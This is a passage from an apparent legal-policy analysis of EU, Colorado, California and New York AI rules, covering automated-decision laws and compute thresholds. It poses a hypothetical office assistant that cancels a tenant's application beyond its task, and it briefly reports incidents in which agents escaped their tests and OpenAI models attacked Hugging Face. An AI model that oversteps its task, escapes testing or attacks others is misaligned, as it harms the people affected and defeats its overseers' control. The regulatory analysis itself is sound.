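Timing also helped, because the Commission published its draft guidelines on 8 May 2026 and the final version on 20 July, about eighteen months after OpenAI released Operator, and could write with actual agents in mind. As with the code for general-purpose models, this was partly luck, since legislators had set the timetable in 2024. Developers had only thirteen days to read the final text before the duty began. They already knew about the rule for unpredictable contacts from the draft, but *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*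 (2026), from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists further guidance on agents among the July additions.

National authorities enforce Article 50, except for systems that the AI Office supervises. The maximum fine is the same as for providers of general-purpose models, with a lower cap for small firms. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, already uses the Commission's test in its own advice, which also mentions agents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, lists no enforcement action, although national cases might not appear there.

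## Colorado's replacement of its AI Act before it took effect

In 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, which the legal blog Byte Back (2026) calls the nation's first comprehensive state AI law. The legislature replaced it two years later, before it took effect. SB 24-205 set duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that resembles the EU's. The replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027, drops that category and instead covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that materially influences important decisions about people. Agents were already in wide use when legislators wrote the new text, but its wording is better suited to software that scores people than to software that acts on its own.

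### Two years of attempted revisions

Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed SB 24-205 in May 2024, and he asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. Lawmakers worked on revisions from the time he signed it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). A bill to amend the law failed in May 2025.

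At a special session that August, legislators considered the *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act*, which would have regulated any technology that processes personal characteristics and produces output to "assist, inform, or replace human decision-making". They could not agree on it, so they removed its contents and used the bill only to postpone the 2024 act to 30 June 2026. Another bill that failed, *Concerning implementing consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, would have required that the use of AI systems comply with the state's existing consumer protection law.

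In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. In it he criticised Colorado's act by name, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. Colorado's act still stood, because a president cannot repeal a state law by order.

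In April 2026 xAI sued to stop the act, and the Justice Department intervened against the state. On 27 April a federal court issued a temporary restraining order that blocked enforcement during the case (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

Legislators already had a draft replacement to work from, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), which the governor-backed Colorado AI Policy Work Group had published in March 2026. According to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, the Senate passed it on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

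Businesses had objected to the cost and breadth of the 2024 act since it passed, and the June deadline forced legislators to act. The March draft came before xAI's lawsuit, so the suit probably affected the timing of the new law more than its content. Agents do not appear to have been a reason for the change, since SB 26-189 never mentions them, although Polis signed it sixteen months after OpenAI released its agent Operator.

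### The old and new definitions

The table compares SB 24-205 with the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered technology | A high-risk AI system, meaning one that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making it | ADMT that someone uses to materially influence a consequential decision |
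| Required link to the decision | The AI system generates a factor that assists in making the decision and is capable of altering its outcome | The output is more than a de minimis (trivial) factor and affects the outcome |
| Consequential decision | A decision with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to a service, or on its cost or terms | A "decision, determination, or action" about a person's access to a service, or about terms that could effectively deny access |
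| Areas | Education, employment, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services | The same areas without legal services |

SB 24-205 expressly covered a system that "makes" a decision, which describes an agent that rejects job applicants on its own. The new act defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal data and generates output "used to make, guide, or assist a decision, judgment, or determination". This wording fits a program that gives a manager a score better than it fits an agent that carries out a task without producing a score.

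The new act's definition of a consequential decision includes an "action", which helps it cover agents. But its definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) does not, and software must meet both definitions before any duties apply.

The new act also requires that an output actually affect the decision, whereas under the 2024 act it was enough that the output could have changed the outcome. If a hiring agent recommends rejecting an applicant and the manager ignores the recommendation, the 2024 act could have applied but the new one does not.

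### What the legislature dropped and kept

SB 24-205 required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The new act drops that duty, along with mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments (Davis Polk, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*, 2026). Following recognised risk-management standards is also no longer a legal defence, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026).

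The impact assessment requirement would have made employers examine a hiring agent before relying on it. Losing that requirement matters more for agents than for older software, because an agent can do harm before anyone reviews its work. However, the old duties dealt with discrimination, so they would not have required a company to prevent an agent from cancelling applications at random.

Companies that deploy covered ADMT still have four main duties:

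- They must tell people that they use it for consequential decisions, which they can do with a prominent public notice.
- Within 30 days of a decision with an adverse outcome, they must describe the decision in plain language and explain the technology's role in it.
- On request, they must give the person a way to correct inaccurate data and, as far as commercially reasonable, have a human review the decision.
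- They must keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years.

A developer must give deployers documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations, but only if it marketed, configured or licensed the product to influence consequential decisions. A company that sells a general office assistant can therefore avoid this duty, much as it can avoid the EU's high-risk rules. Its customer can't avoid a deployer's duties in the same way, because those depend on how the customer uses the product.

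The developer must also tell deployers about material updates, including changes to model parameters and default settings. This duty would cover a new version of an agent that sends rejections without asking for approval. It probably does not cover an agent whose behaviour gradually changes because of notes it has kept, since the developer has not released an update.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation that can be corrected, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and a company cannot defend itself by saying that it used ADMT. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the act also voids contract clauses that protect a company from liability for its own discriminatory use of ADMT. An agent's vendor and its customer therefore cannot agree that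 one will bear liability for the other's discriminatory use.

### A hiring agent

Suppose an employer in Denver receives 87 applications and has an AI agent choose ten people to interview. The agent reads the applicants' CVs, looks up their past work, ranks the applicants and emails rejections to the other 77.

The new act covers this agent because the agent produces rankings from personal data, the rankings determine who gets an interview, and employment is a covered area. The act's exemption for routine work, such as scheduling and the "communication of decisions", covers only sending the emails, not the ranking behind them. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) include an example with the same numbers, in which covered ADMT picks ten interviewees from a pool of 87.

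The employer must therefore explain the outcome to each of the 77, even if they do not ask. Under the August draft, citing its "internal standards" would be too vague. If the agent inferred something about an applicant, such as their socioeconomic status, the employer would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it. An employer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would break the law.

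That last rule could matter more for agents than any of the definitions. The act does not explicitly require a log of an agent's steps, but an employer could hardly explain a rejection without one that shows what the agent read and which scores it produced.

The employer must also offer human review where commercially reasonable. The August draft would bar ADMT from assisting the reviewer, who should, if feasible, be independent of the original decision. If all 77 applicants asked for a review, the employer would lose much of the time the agent had saved. The draft allows an employer to cite cost, but only with specific evidence.

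### An assistant that cancels a tenant's application

A harder case is an agent that affects someone without being told to make a decision. Suppose a property manager asks an office agent to clear old files from a rental system. The agent finds an application with a missing payslip, treats it as abandoned and cancels it, and the flat goes to somebody else.

The company could argue that the act does not apply because nobody used an output to decide anything. It used the assistant to tidy files, and the words "used to materially influence" suggest that the act requires a purpose. It could also argue that a cancellation is an action, while the definition of ADMT covers only output that contributes to a "decision, judgment, or determination". On this view, the assistant made an administrative mistake, and the tenant would have to rely on other law.

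The tenant has the better argument. The assistant had to classify the application as abandoned before it cancelled anything. That classification is an output about an individual, and the cancellation is an "action" that affected the tenant's access to housing. The assistant's instruction to the rental system is technically also an output, because the model generated it as text. The act does not require a person to stand between the output and the decision.

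The attorney general's office seems to read the act this way. The August draft's examples of adverse outcomes include a closed bank account and a debt that a bank refers to collections with an automated system as "the sole basis." Both are actions as well as decisions. The draft also defines "deploy" as making use of covered ADMT "in a way that" materially influences a consequential decision, so the definition depends more on the result than on the company's purpose. But in all these examples the company chose to use the technology for that kind of decision, and none involves software that went beyond its task.

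The act's exemptions probably do not help the company. One covers tools that individuals use "solely" to organise or present information for human review of administrative processing. An assistant that cancels applications does more than that. Another exempts routine workflow management, but only if it does not materially influence someone's access to a covered service.

Another exemption covers technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to provide information or generate content. A product qualifies only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits such use. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) complains that the words "configured" and "intended" create uncertainty for providers of general-purpose assistants, because customers may decide on their own to use those products for consequential decisions.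 The exemption fits a chatbot that answers questions about renting, but an assistant with permission to change rental records does more than provide information.

The argument for coverage is weaker if the assistant cancels the wrong file through a technical error. Such an error involves no judgment about the tenant, and the act exempts data processing that involves no inference about a person and does not materially influence a consequential decision. The tenant could still argue that the cancellation influenced the outcome, but if the cancellation is both the output and the decision, it is hard to call the output a factor in the decision. Legislators could have avoided this problem by defining ADMT to include technology that takes actions that affect people.

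Even if the act applies, its duties may not help the tenant in time. The property manager must give notice before using the technology for a consequential decision, which is difficult if it does not expect to use it that way. It must also explain the outcome within 30 days, but it may not know that the assistant cancelled anything. The right to human review is more useful. The August draft would presume that review is commercially reasonable when someone faces severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing, and would suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible". That could save the tenant's application if the flat is still empty.

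### The attorney general's rules

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, and allows rules that clarify "materially influence". The office invited informal comments from 15 June to 13 July, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) page. It filed draft rules on 11 August and promised a revised draft by 23 September, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The revised draft is dated 6 October, and the public hearing was on 26 October.

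The attorney general does not appear to have published final rules by 5 December 2026. The text of the act sets an effective date of 1 January without conditions, although Davis Polk writes that the act takes effect then only if the rulemaking is complete. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) mentions xAI's pending case as another possible cause of delay.

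Neither the August notice nor the part of the draft on automated decisions mentions AI agents. The draft comes closest in its rule for "midstream developers", companies that build covered ADMT into their own products. It gives the example of a company that integrates other firms' language models into an application and sells it to customers who add their own data. Many agents reach the market this way. The company would have to collect the model developers' documentation as far as possible and pass it on. But the developer of a general-purpose model may owe no documentation under the act, so the company may have little to pass on.

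The most disputed question in the rulemaking is how much influence an output must have for the act to apply. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offers two standards. Standard 1 would exclude only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" factor, so an agent's score could count even if other information mattered more. Standard 2 would exclude any factor that is not "substantial", and a score might not count if independent information played a significantly larger role.

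The office chose Standard 2, according to Crenshaw (2026), whose submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, supports the choice. This brings back the phrase "substantial factor" from the 2024 act with a narrower meaning. In that act, it included anything that assisted in a decision and could have changed it. The choice may be open to challenge because "de minimis" ordinarily means trivial, and a factor can be more than trivial but well short of substantial.

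Under both standards, an output is presumed to materially influence a decision if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it or saw data that the system had screened, and the outcome is consistent with it. Under Standard 2, a company can rebut the presumption with evidence that someone with the necessary authority and understanding reviewed substantial independent information.

Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may agree with the software for independent reasons. The objection has some force, but the employer has the records, and a rejected applicant has no way to prove that the manager simply followed the agent. Under the presumption, the employer must show that the review was real, which is a reasonable burden if it has kept proper notes.

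Agents also make "independent" information harder to find. A hiring agent may choose which references to request, summarise the replies and decide which parts of a CV to show the manager. If the manager reads only what the agent provides, the agent has shaped all the evidence. The presumption partly addresses this because it covers outputs that screen what the decision-maker sees. Final rules could add that an agent's summaries do not count as independent information.

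The presumption may not apply to a fully autonomous agent, because if nobody reviews the agent's output, there may be no decision-maker as the rule uses the term. The act's definition would still cover the agent, and the August draft repeatedly treats fully automated decisions as covered. An explicit example of an agent acting alone would remove the doubt without new legislation.

Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified at the October hearing that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. Business groups asked for more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, so an assistant that cancels an application by accident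 is unlikely to be an early priority.

### California's regulations

California dealt with automated decisions by regulation. In November 2020, voters approved a ballot measure that created a privacy agency and told it to write rules on them. The agency spent four years on preparatory work before it began formal rulemaking in November 2024. Its board adopted the rules in July 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them that September, about ten months after the formal process began. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's act takes effect and more than six years after the vote.

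The agency narrowed the definition during that formal stage. The November 2024 draft covered technology that processes personal information to "execute a decision", replace human decision-making or substantially facilitate it. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they exclude technology that merely helps a person decide. The agency also deleted "execute a decision", probably the best description of an agent in either state's texts.

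Under the final rules, a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

A manager who approves the hiring agent's rejections without reading the applications does not meet this test, so California treats the decision as automated. If the manager meets all three requirements, the rules do not apply, even if the agent did most of the work. Colorado's Standard 2 uses similar criteria, but the employer must meet them to rebut a presumption. The table applies the two regimes to the hiring agent and the rental assistant, assuming that Colorado keeps Standard 2.

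| Situation | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rejects applicants and nobody reviews its work | The act applies | The rules apply |
| A manager approves every rejection without reading the applications | The act applies, and the employer would struggle to rebut the presumption | The rules apply |
| A qualified manager studies each application and can overrule the agent | The presumption applies if the manager agrees with the agent, but the employer can probably rebut it | The rules do not apply |
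| The assistant cancels a rental application that nobody asked it to assess | The act probably applies | The rules probably apply, but the company could argue that it never used an output to make a decision |

California gives people stronger rights where its rules apply. A business must generally let people opt out of the technology or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Tools that a business uses solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job are exempt if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. A narrow scoring tool may qualify, but an agent that also predicts whether the applicant will stay in the job probably would not.

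The rules also apply only to businesses that California's privacy law covers. Zweifel-Keegan gives the thresholds as about $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A small property company that meets none of these could let an assistant handle every rental application without following the rules. Colorado's act has no such size limit. Neither state can enforce these duties before 1 January 2027.

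## The computing threshold in California and New York, and who may change it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, regulates the most powerful AI models based on how much computing a developer used to train them, whereas the state's rules on automated decisions depend on how a business uses its software. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses the same computing test and applies from 1 January 2027.

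In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below the computing threshold in both the California and New York laws. The threshold therefore misses some of the models that run today's agents. California's legislature has kept the power to change the threshold in its law, while New York's financial regulator can probably only interpret the one in New York's.

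### Who the laws cover

The California Department of Technology sets out the three definitions in SB 53 on its website:

- A frontier model is a foundation (general-purpose) model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing on it.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

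The computing count for a model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Connecting the model to a browser or a command line does not add to the count, and the same is true under the EU threshold. Heron, the hypothetical model that passed the EU's threshold with 1.02 × 10^25 operations, would need almost ten times as many operations to become a frontier model in California.

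A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, even if it sells nothing. An unreleased model can be a frontier model while its developer is still testing it, so California avoids one of the EU's difficulties with the 2026 incidents.

The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A start-up that trains a model above the threshold in 2026 and earns $600 million that year becomes a large frontier developer only in 2027. Until then it has the lighter duties of an ordinary frontier developer. A small laboratory that belongs to a large group does not get this delay, because its affiliates' revenue counts.

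New York reached the same definitions in two steps. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators pass agreed amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026. Davis Polk explains that the amendments bring the act closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that they align key definitions with California's but leave other parts of the two laws quite different. Illinois has since passed a frontier-model law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

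### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of capabilities. Kaplan said that many had taken considerably fewer operations, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the number.

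The figures include reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, confirmed this after readers asked. This matters legally because SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning. If Anthropic had reported only the first stage of training, the models could still have been above the threshold.

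The disclosure covers most of the released models, so a few may have exceeded 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, guesses that the most capable lines, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it and that several Opus models did not. Anthropic has not confirmed which models did. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, says Anthropic also has three unreleased models. The disclosure does not cover them.

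Kaplan also predicted, as 机器之心 reports it, that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. This prediction is more worrying for the two laws. He reasons that better algorithms now contribute more to capabilities than larger training runs do. He still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it to run experiments and produce training data.

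If that prediction is right, a new company could build one of the world's most capable agents, earn billions of dollars from it and have no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Its revenue would not bring it under either law, because the revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. But SB 53 covers a company that "has trained" a frontier model, so on a literal reading, a company that once passed the threshold remains a frontier developer even if all its later models stay below it.

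### A developer with models on both sides of the line

Even if a company still counts as a frontier developer, that status may have little effect on its models below the threshold. Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue sells two models, Osprey and Kestrel. It trained Osprey, its largest, with 2.4 × 10^26 operations. It trained Kestrel with 9 × 10^25 operations, including extensive training in using tools, so most customers use Kestrel for their agents.

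Osprey makes the company a large frontier developer, but SB 53 ties most of a developer's duties to its frontier models. The company must publish a transparency report when it releases Osprey, and its safety framework must cover Osprey. According to the legislative digest of *SB 53*, it must also send state officials summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of "its frontier models". None of these duties clearly applies to Kestrel.

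Even the whistleblower protection may be incomplete. It covers certain employees of a frontier developer, including those who work only on Kestrel. But the law defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so an employee who warned that Kestrel was dangerous might need another ground for protection, such as a breach of the law.

The company could apply its framework to Kestrel voluntarily, and it would have good reasons to. A customer would find it odd if the company tested its less popular model for dangerous autonomous behaviour but not the one that runs the agents. If the company did leave Kestrel out, though, the state would have little to enforce under the law.

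If the company uses another 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train Kestrel further with reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^26 and Kestrel becomes a frontier model. The company would have to keep a running total over the model's life, as developers do under the EU guidelines.

It is not always clear what counts toward that total, and the method of counting can determine whether a model near the threshold crosses it. Suppose Osprey has a trillion parameters and was used to generate 10 trillion tokens of training text for Kestrel. Generating that text takes about 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 operations. If this counts as part of Kestrel's training, the original total was already 1.1 × 10^26. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should count the computing used to generate private training data. SB 53 refers only to "computing for the original training run" and to later modifications,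 so the company could reasonably leave it out.

### An agent built on another company's model

A different problem arises when one company trains a model and another turns it into an agent. Suppose a software company downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train it to operate business software. SB 53 counts these operations, together with those used in the original training, toward the threshold for a frontier model. It is less clear whether the software company becomes a frontier developer.

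The answer depends on whose computing counts. The table shows both readings for three open-weight models of different sizes.

| Original training | Software company's training | Total | Frontier developer if each company's own computing counts | Frontier developer if the total counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 9.7 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^26 | Nobody | The software company |
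| 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | 2.05 × 10^26 | The original developer | Both companies |

The case for counting the total is that the definition of a frontier developer refers to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the original training run. A company that modifies a very powerful model would then be responsible for the resulting model.

The narrower reading is stronger. A frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of computing, and the software company has used only 5 × 10^24 operations. The instruction to the Department of Technology also supports this reading, because the definition is meant to cover developers "who are themselves at the frontier". A company that downloads somebody else's model and uses a few per cent more computing on it does not fit that description well.

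The narrower reading also spares small companies. If the model's total training compute counted, a company with ten employees could become a frontier developer by slightly adjusting a large open-weight model. It would then have to publish a transparency report about a model whose original training it knows little about.

However, the case in the middle row of the table then involves a frontier model but no frontier developer. The original developer stopped just short of the threshold, and the software company's additional computing pushed the total over it but was too little on its own to make that company a frontier developer. Nobody therefore has to publish a transparency report for the finished agent. This could happen by accident, because the software company cannot calculate the total if the original developer keeps its figures secret.

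If the software company itself used more than 10^26 operations to modify the model, it would be a frontier developer on either reading. Very few companies that build agents on other firms' models are likely to use that much computing power.

### How California's definitions can change

California has considered giving an agency the power to keep such definitions current. SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, according to a summary on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models within that agency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, warning in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

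A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Earlier drafts let the attorney general change one of the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power before passing the bill. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek civil penalties. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions but can only recommend changes.

Section 22757.14 requires the department to assess recent evidence by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. It must recommend whether and how to update any of the three definitions, and send its report to the legislature. According to the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department has to take five matters into account:

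- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and public bodies
- whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, preferably before it trains or deploys a model
- how complicated it is to work out whether the law covers a company or model
- whether outsiders can check the answer

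The department must also align its recommendation with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25, the department would probably have to recommend it.

Training compute does well on two of these criteria because developers can estimate it before they start training and a single number is simple to apply. It does worse on outside verification. If outsiders have typically overestimated the compute used to train Claude models, they can't reliably tell which of those models are frontier models unless the developer discloses it.

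One alternative to a computing threshold is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories use it to set limits. Kaplan objects that it does not capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to figures that 机器之心 reports, GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, but also a lower score on Anthropic's index of general capabilities, at 137 against 149. A legal limit based on loss could therefore cover a less capable model but not a more capable one.

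A capability test would be closer to what matters for agents, but it would give less warning than a computing threshold because a developer can run it only once it has a model to test. Section 22757.14 would still permit the department to recommend a capability test, because it calls for a definition that covers models "at the frontier" and does not limit the department to a new number. But the five criteria do not mention autonomy or tools, and several favour a simple measure, so the department seems more likely to recommend a lower computing threshold.

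Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, according to 机器之心. That would match the EU's figure and cover Kestrel, Heron and probably many of the Claude models below 10^26. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected when Anthropic proposed the same figure in a draft federal bill. He thinks the bill would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

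Sacks is right about the trend, since training with 10^25 operations becomes cheaper every year. California's revenue test would reduce the problem. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would become a frontier developer under a threshold of 10^25, but it would not have the duties that SB 53 reserves for large frontier developers. Legislators could also lower the threshold only for large companies, which is closer to what Anthropic has asked for.

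### What the department has done

The Department of Technology asked the public for advice by 1 June 2026. Its online form had sections for each of the three definitions. The department planned information sessions on how to respond and promised to publish the responses under their authors' names.

The department does not appear to have published its recommendations by 5 December 2026, though it had until 1 January 2027. An entry in the state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, still showed no filing in August.

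Kaplan's disclosure came six months after the deadline for public input and four weeks before the report was due. The department said it would review only input submitted through its form by the deadline. But the law requires it to assess "recent evidence and developments", which surely includes a leading developer's statement that most of its new models fall outside the definition. If the first report ignores the disclosure, the department must return to the question within a year.

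The legislature may have expected the threshold to become too low. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes the yearly review as protection against "scope creep", in which cheaper computing brings more companies over a fixed threshold. Some forecasts for the EU's lower threshold supported that expectation. Anthropic's figures suggest that a fixed threshold can also become too high, because developers learn to make stronger models with less computing. Both can happen at once, so the law can cover more models while missing some of the strongest.

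A separate review may matter more than the Department of Technology's. After the incidents in which agents escaped their tests, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) in September. On 18 November the Government Operations Agency, which includes the department, published recommendations it had drawn up with four outside experts and the state's emergency office.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes a recommendation that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Another recommendation would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If legislators took "all AI companies" literally, every AI company would have some safety duties regardless of the computing threshold, though the threshold might still determine how many. The announcement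 does not propose a new figure for the threshold.

These recommendations need legislation too. Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, so his successor will sign or veto any bill. A bill that passes in the 2027 session would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, about thirteen months after Kaplan's disclosure. An urgency bill could take effect sooner, but it requires a two-thirds majority in both houses.

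### New York's financial regulator

New York's amended RAISE Act gives an agency more power, though perhaps not over the threshold. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's authority to make and enforce rules as broad. The firm expects that the department may try to lead on frontier AI as it has on cybersecurity, which it has regulated for almost a decade.

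According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary from an insurance publisher, the office may adopt rules "to implement the provisions" of the Act as needed. A power to implement a statute does not normally include a power to rewrite it. If the office lowered the threshold to 10^25, a developer of a model between the two figures could argue in court that only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold it chose, and would probably win.

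The office has a better claim to decide how companies apply the definition. It could say whether the text that Osprey wrote counts towards Kestrel's training, or how a software company should estimate the computing behind a model it has downloaded. It could perhaps also say whether a company that modifies an open-weight model counts only its own computing. Such rules could move some models above or below the threshold without changing the number. California has no agency with a comparable general power over SB 53's definitions, so its courts would have to settle these questions when the attorney general brought a case.

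The Act's provision on incident reporting shows how legislators can go further when they want to. Davis Polk explains that the office may approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for reporting incidents. A company may then follow the approved federal standard instead, so the office can change what the company has to do in practice when reporting incidents.

As of 5 December 2026, the Department of Financial Services does not appear to have proposed any rules under the RAISE Act. New York normally gives the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposed rule. Unless the department uses an emergency procedure, the Act will therefore take effect on 1 January 2027 without rules that clarify its definitions.

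### Agency rules or legislation

The two states and their earlier drafts offer four ways to keep a definition current.

| Text | Who reviews the definition | What that body can do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Government Operations Agency | Update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year |
| Earlier drafts of SB 53 | Attorney general | Change one of the definitions by regulation |
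| SB 53 as passed | Department of Technology | Recommend changes to the legislature every year |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Adopt rules to implement the Act, but probably not replace the threshold |

Supporters of agency rules can cite the Claude figures. A specialist regulator could ask developers for confidential data, notice that the best models were falling below the computing threshold and propose a change without waiting for a legislative session. It could also fix small faults that are too technical to interest most legislators, such as the frontier model with no frontier developer.

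A California agency often needs most of a year to finish a regulation, as the privacy agency did with its rules on automated decisions. Legislators could pass a simple change to the threshold in about the same time. An agency's main advantage is that it can start whenever the evidence appears, without a legislative majority. But it may choose not to act, as with the European Commission, which has left the EU's threshold unchanged.

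One good reason to keep the decision with legislators is that the threshold determines which companies have duties and may face penalties, and voters can hold legislators accountable for that choice. Giving the decision to the attorney general would have let the official who enforces SB 53 decide which companies it covers. Developers also plan large training runs many months ahead, so they need to know the rules before they commit the money. An agency could meet that concern by announcing changes early and exempting runs that had already begun.

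In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and colleagues write that lawmakers may entrench poor policies if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to help by making developers publish evidence about risks, which lawmakers can use to improve the law. But that evidence is mainly about frontier models. If more of the leading agents run on models below the 10^26 threshold, the state will learn less about them just when it needs to decide whether to lower it.

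The legislature could deal with much of this by letting an agency set the threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, while requiring a year's notice and keeping the revenue test in the statute. Companies would know the range in advance, and the agency could respond to a disclosure like Kaplan's without a new law. The threshold would still measure only training compute, so Kestrel's tools and autonomy would not affect whether it was covered. To take those into account, legislators would also have to let the agency designate models based on their capabilities, as the European Commission can.

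## How California and New York treat harm done by a model acting on its own

The computing threshold determines which developers SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. Those developers' duties depend largely on two other terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". Both terms apply to models that act on their own, whatever the product's intended purpose. But the laws set a high threshold for harm, and California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report its models' attack on Hugging Face.

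### Catastrophic risk

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

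- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
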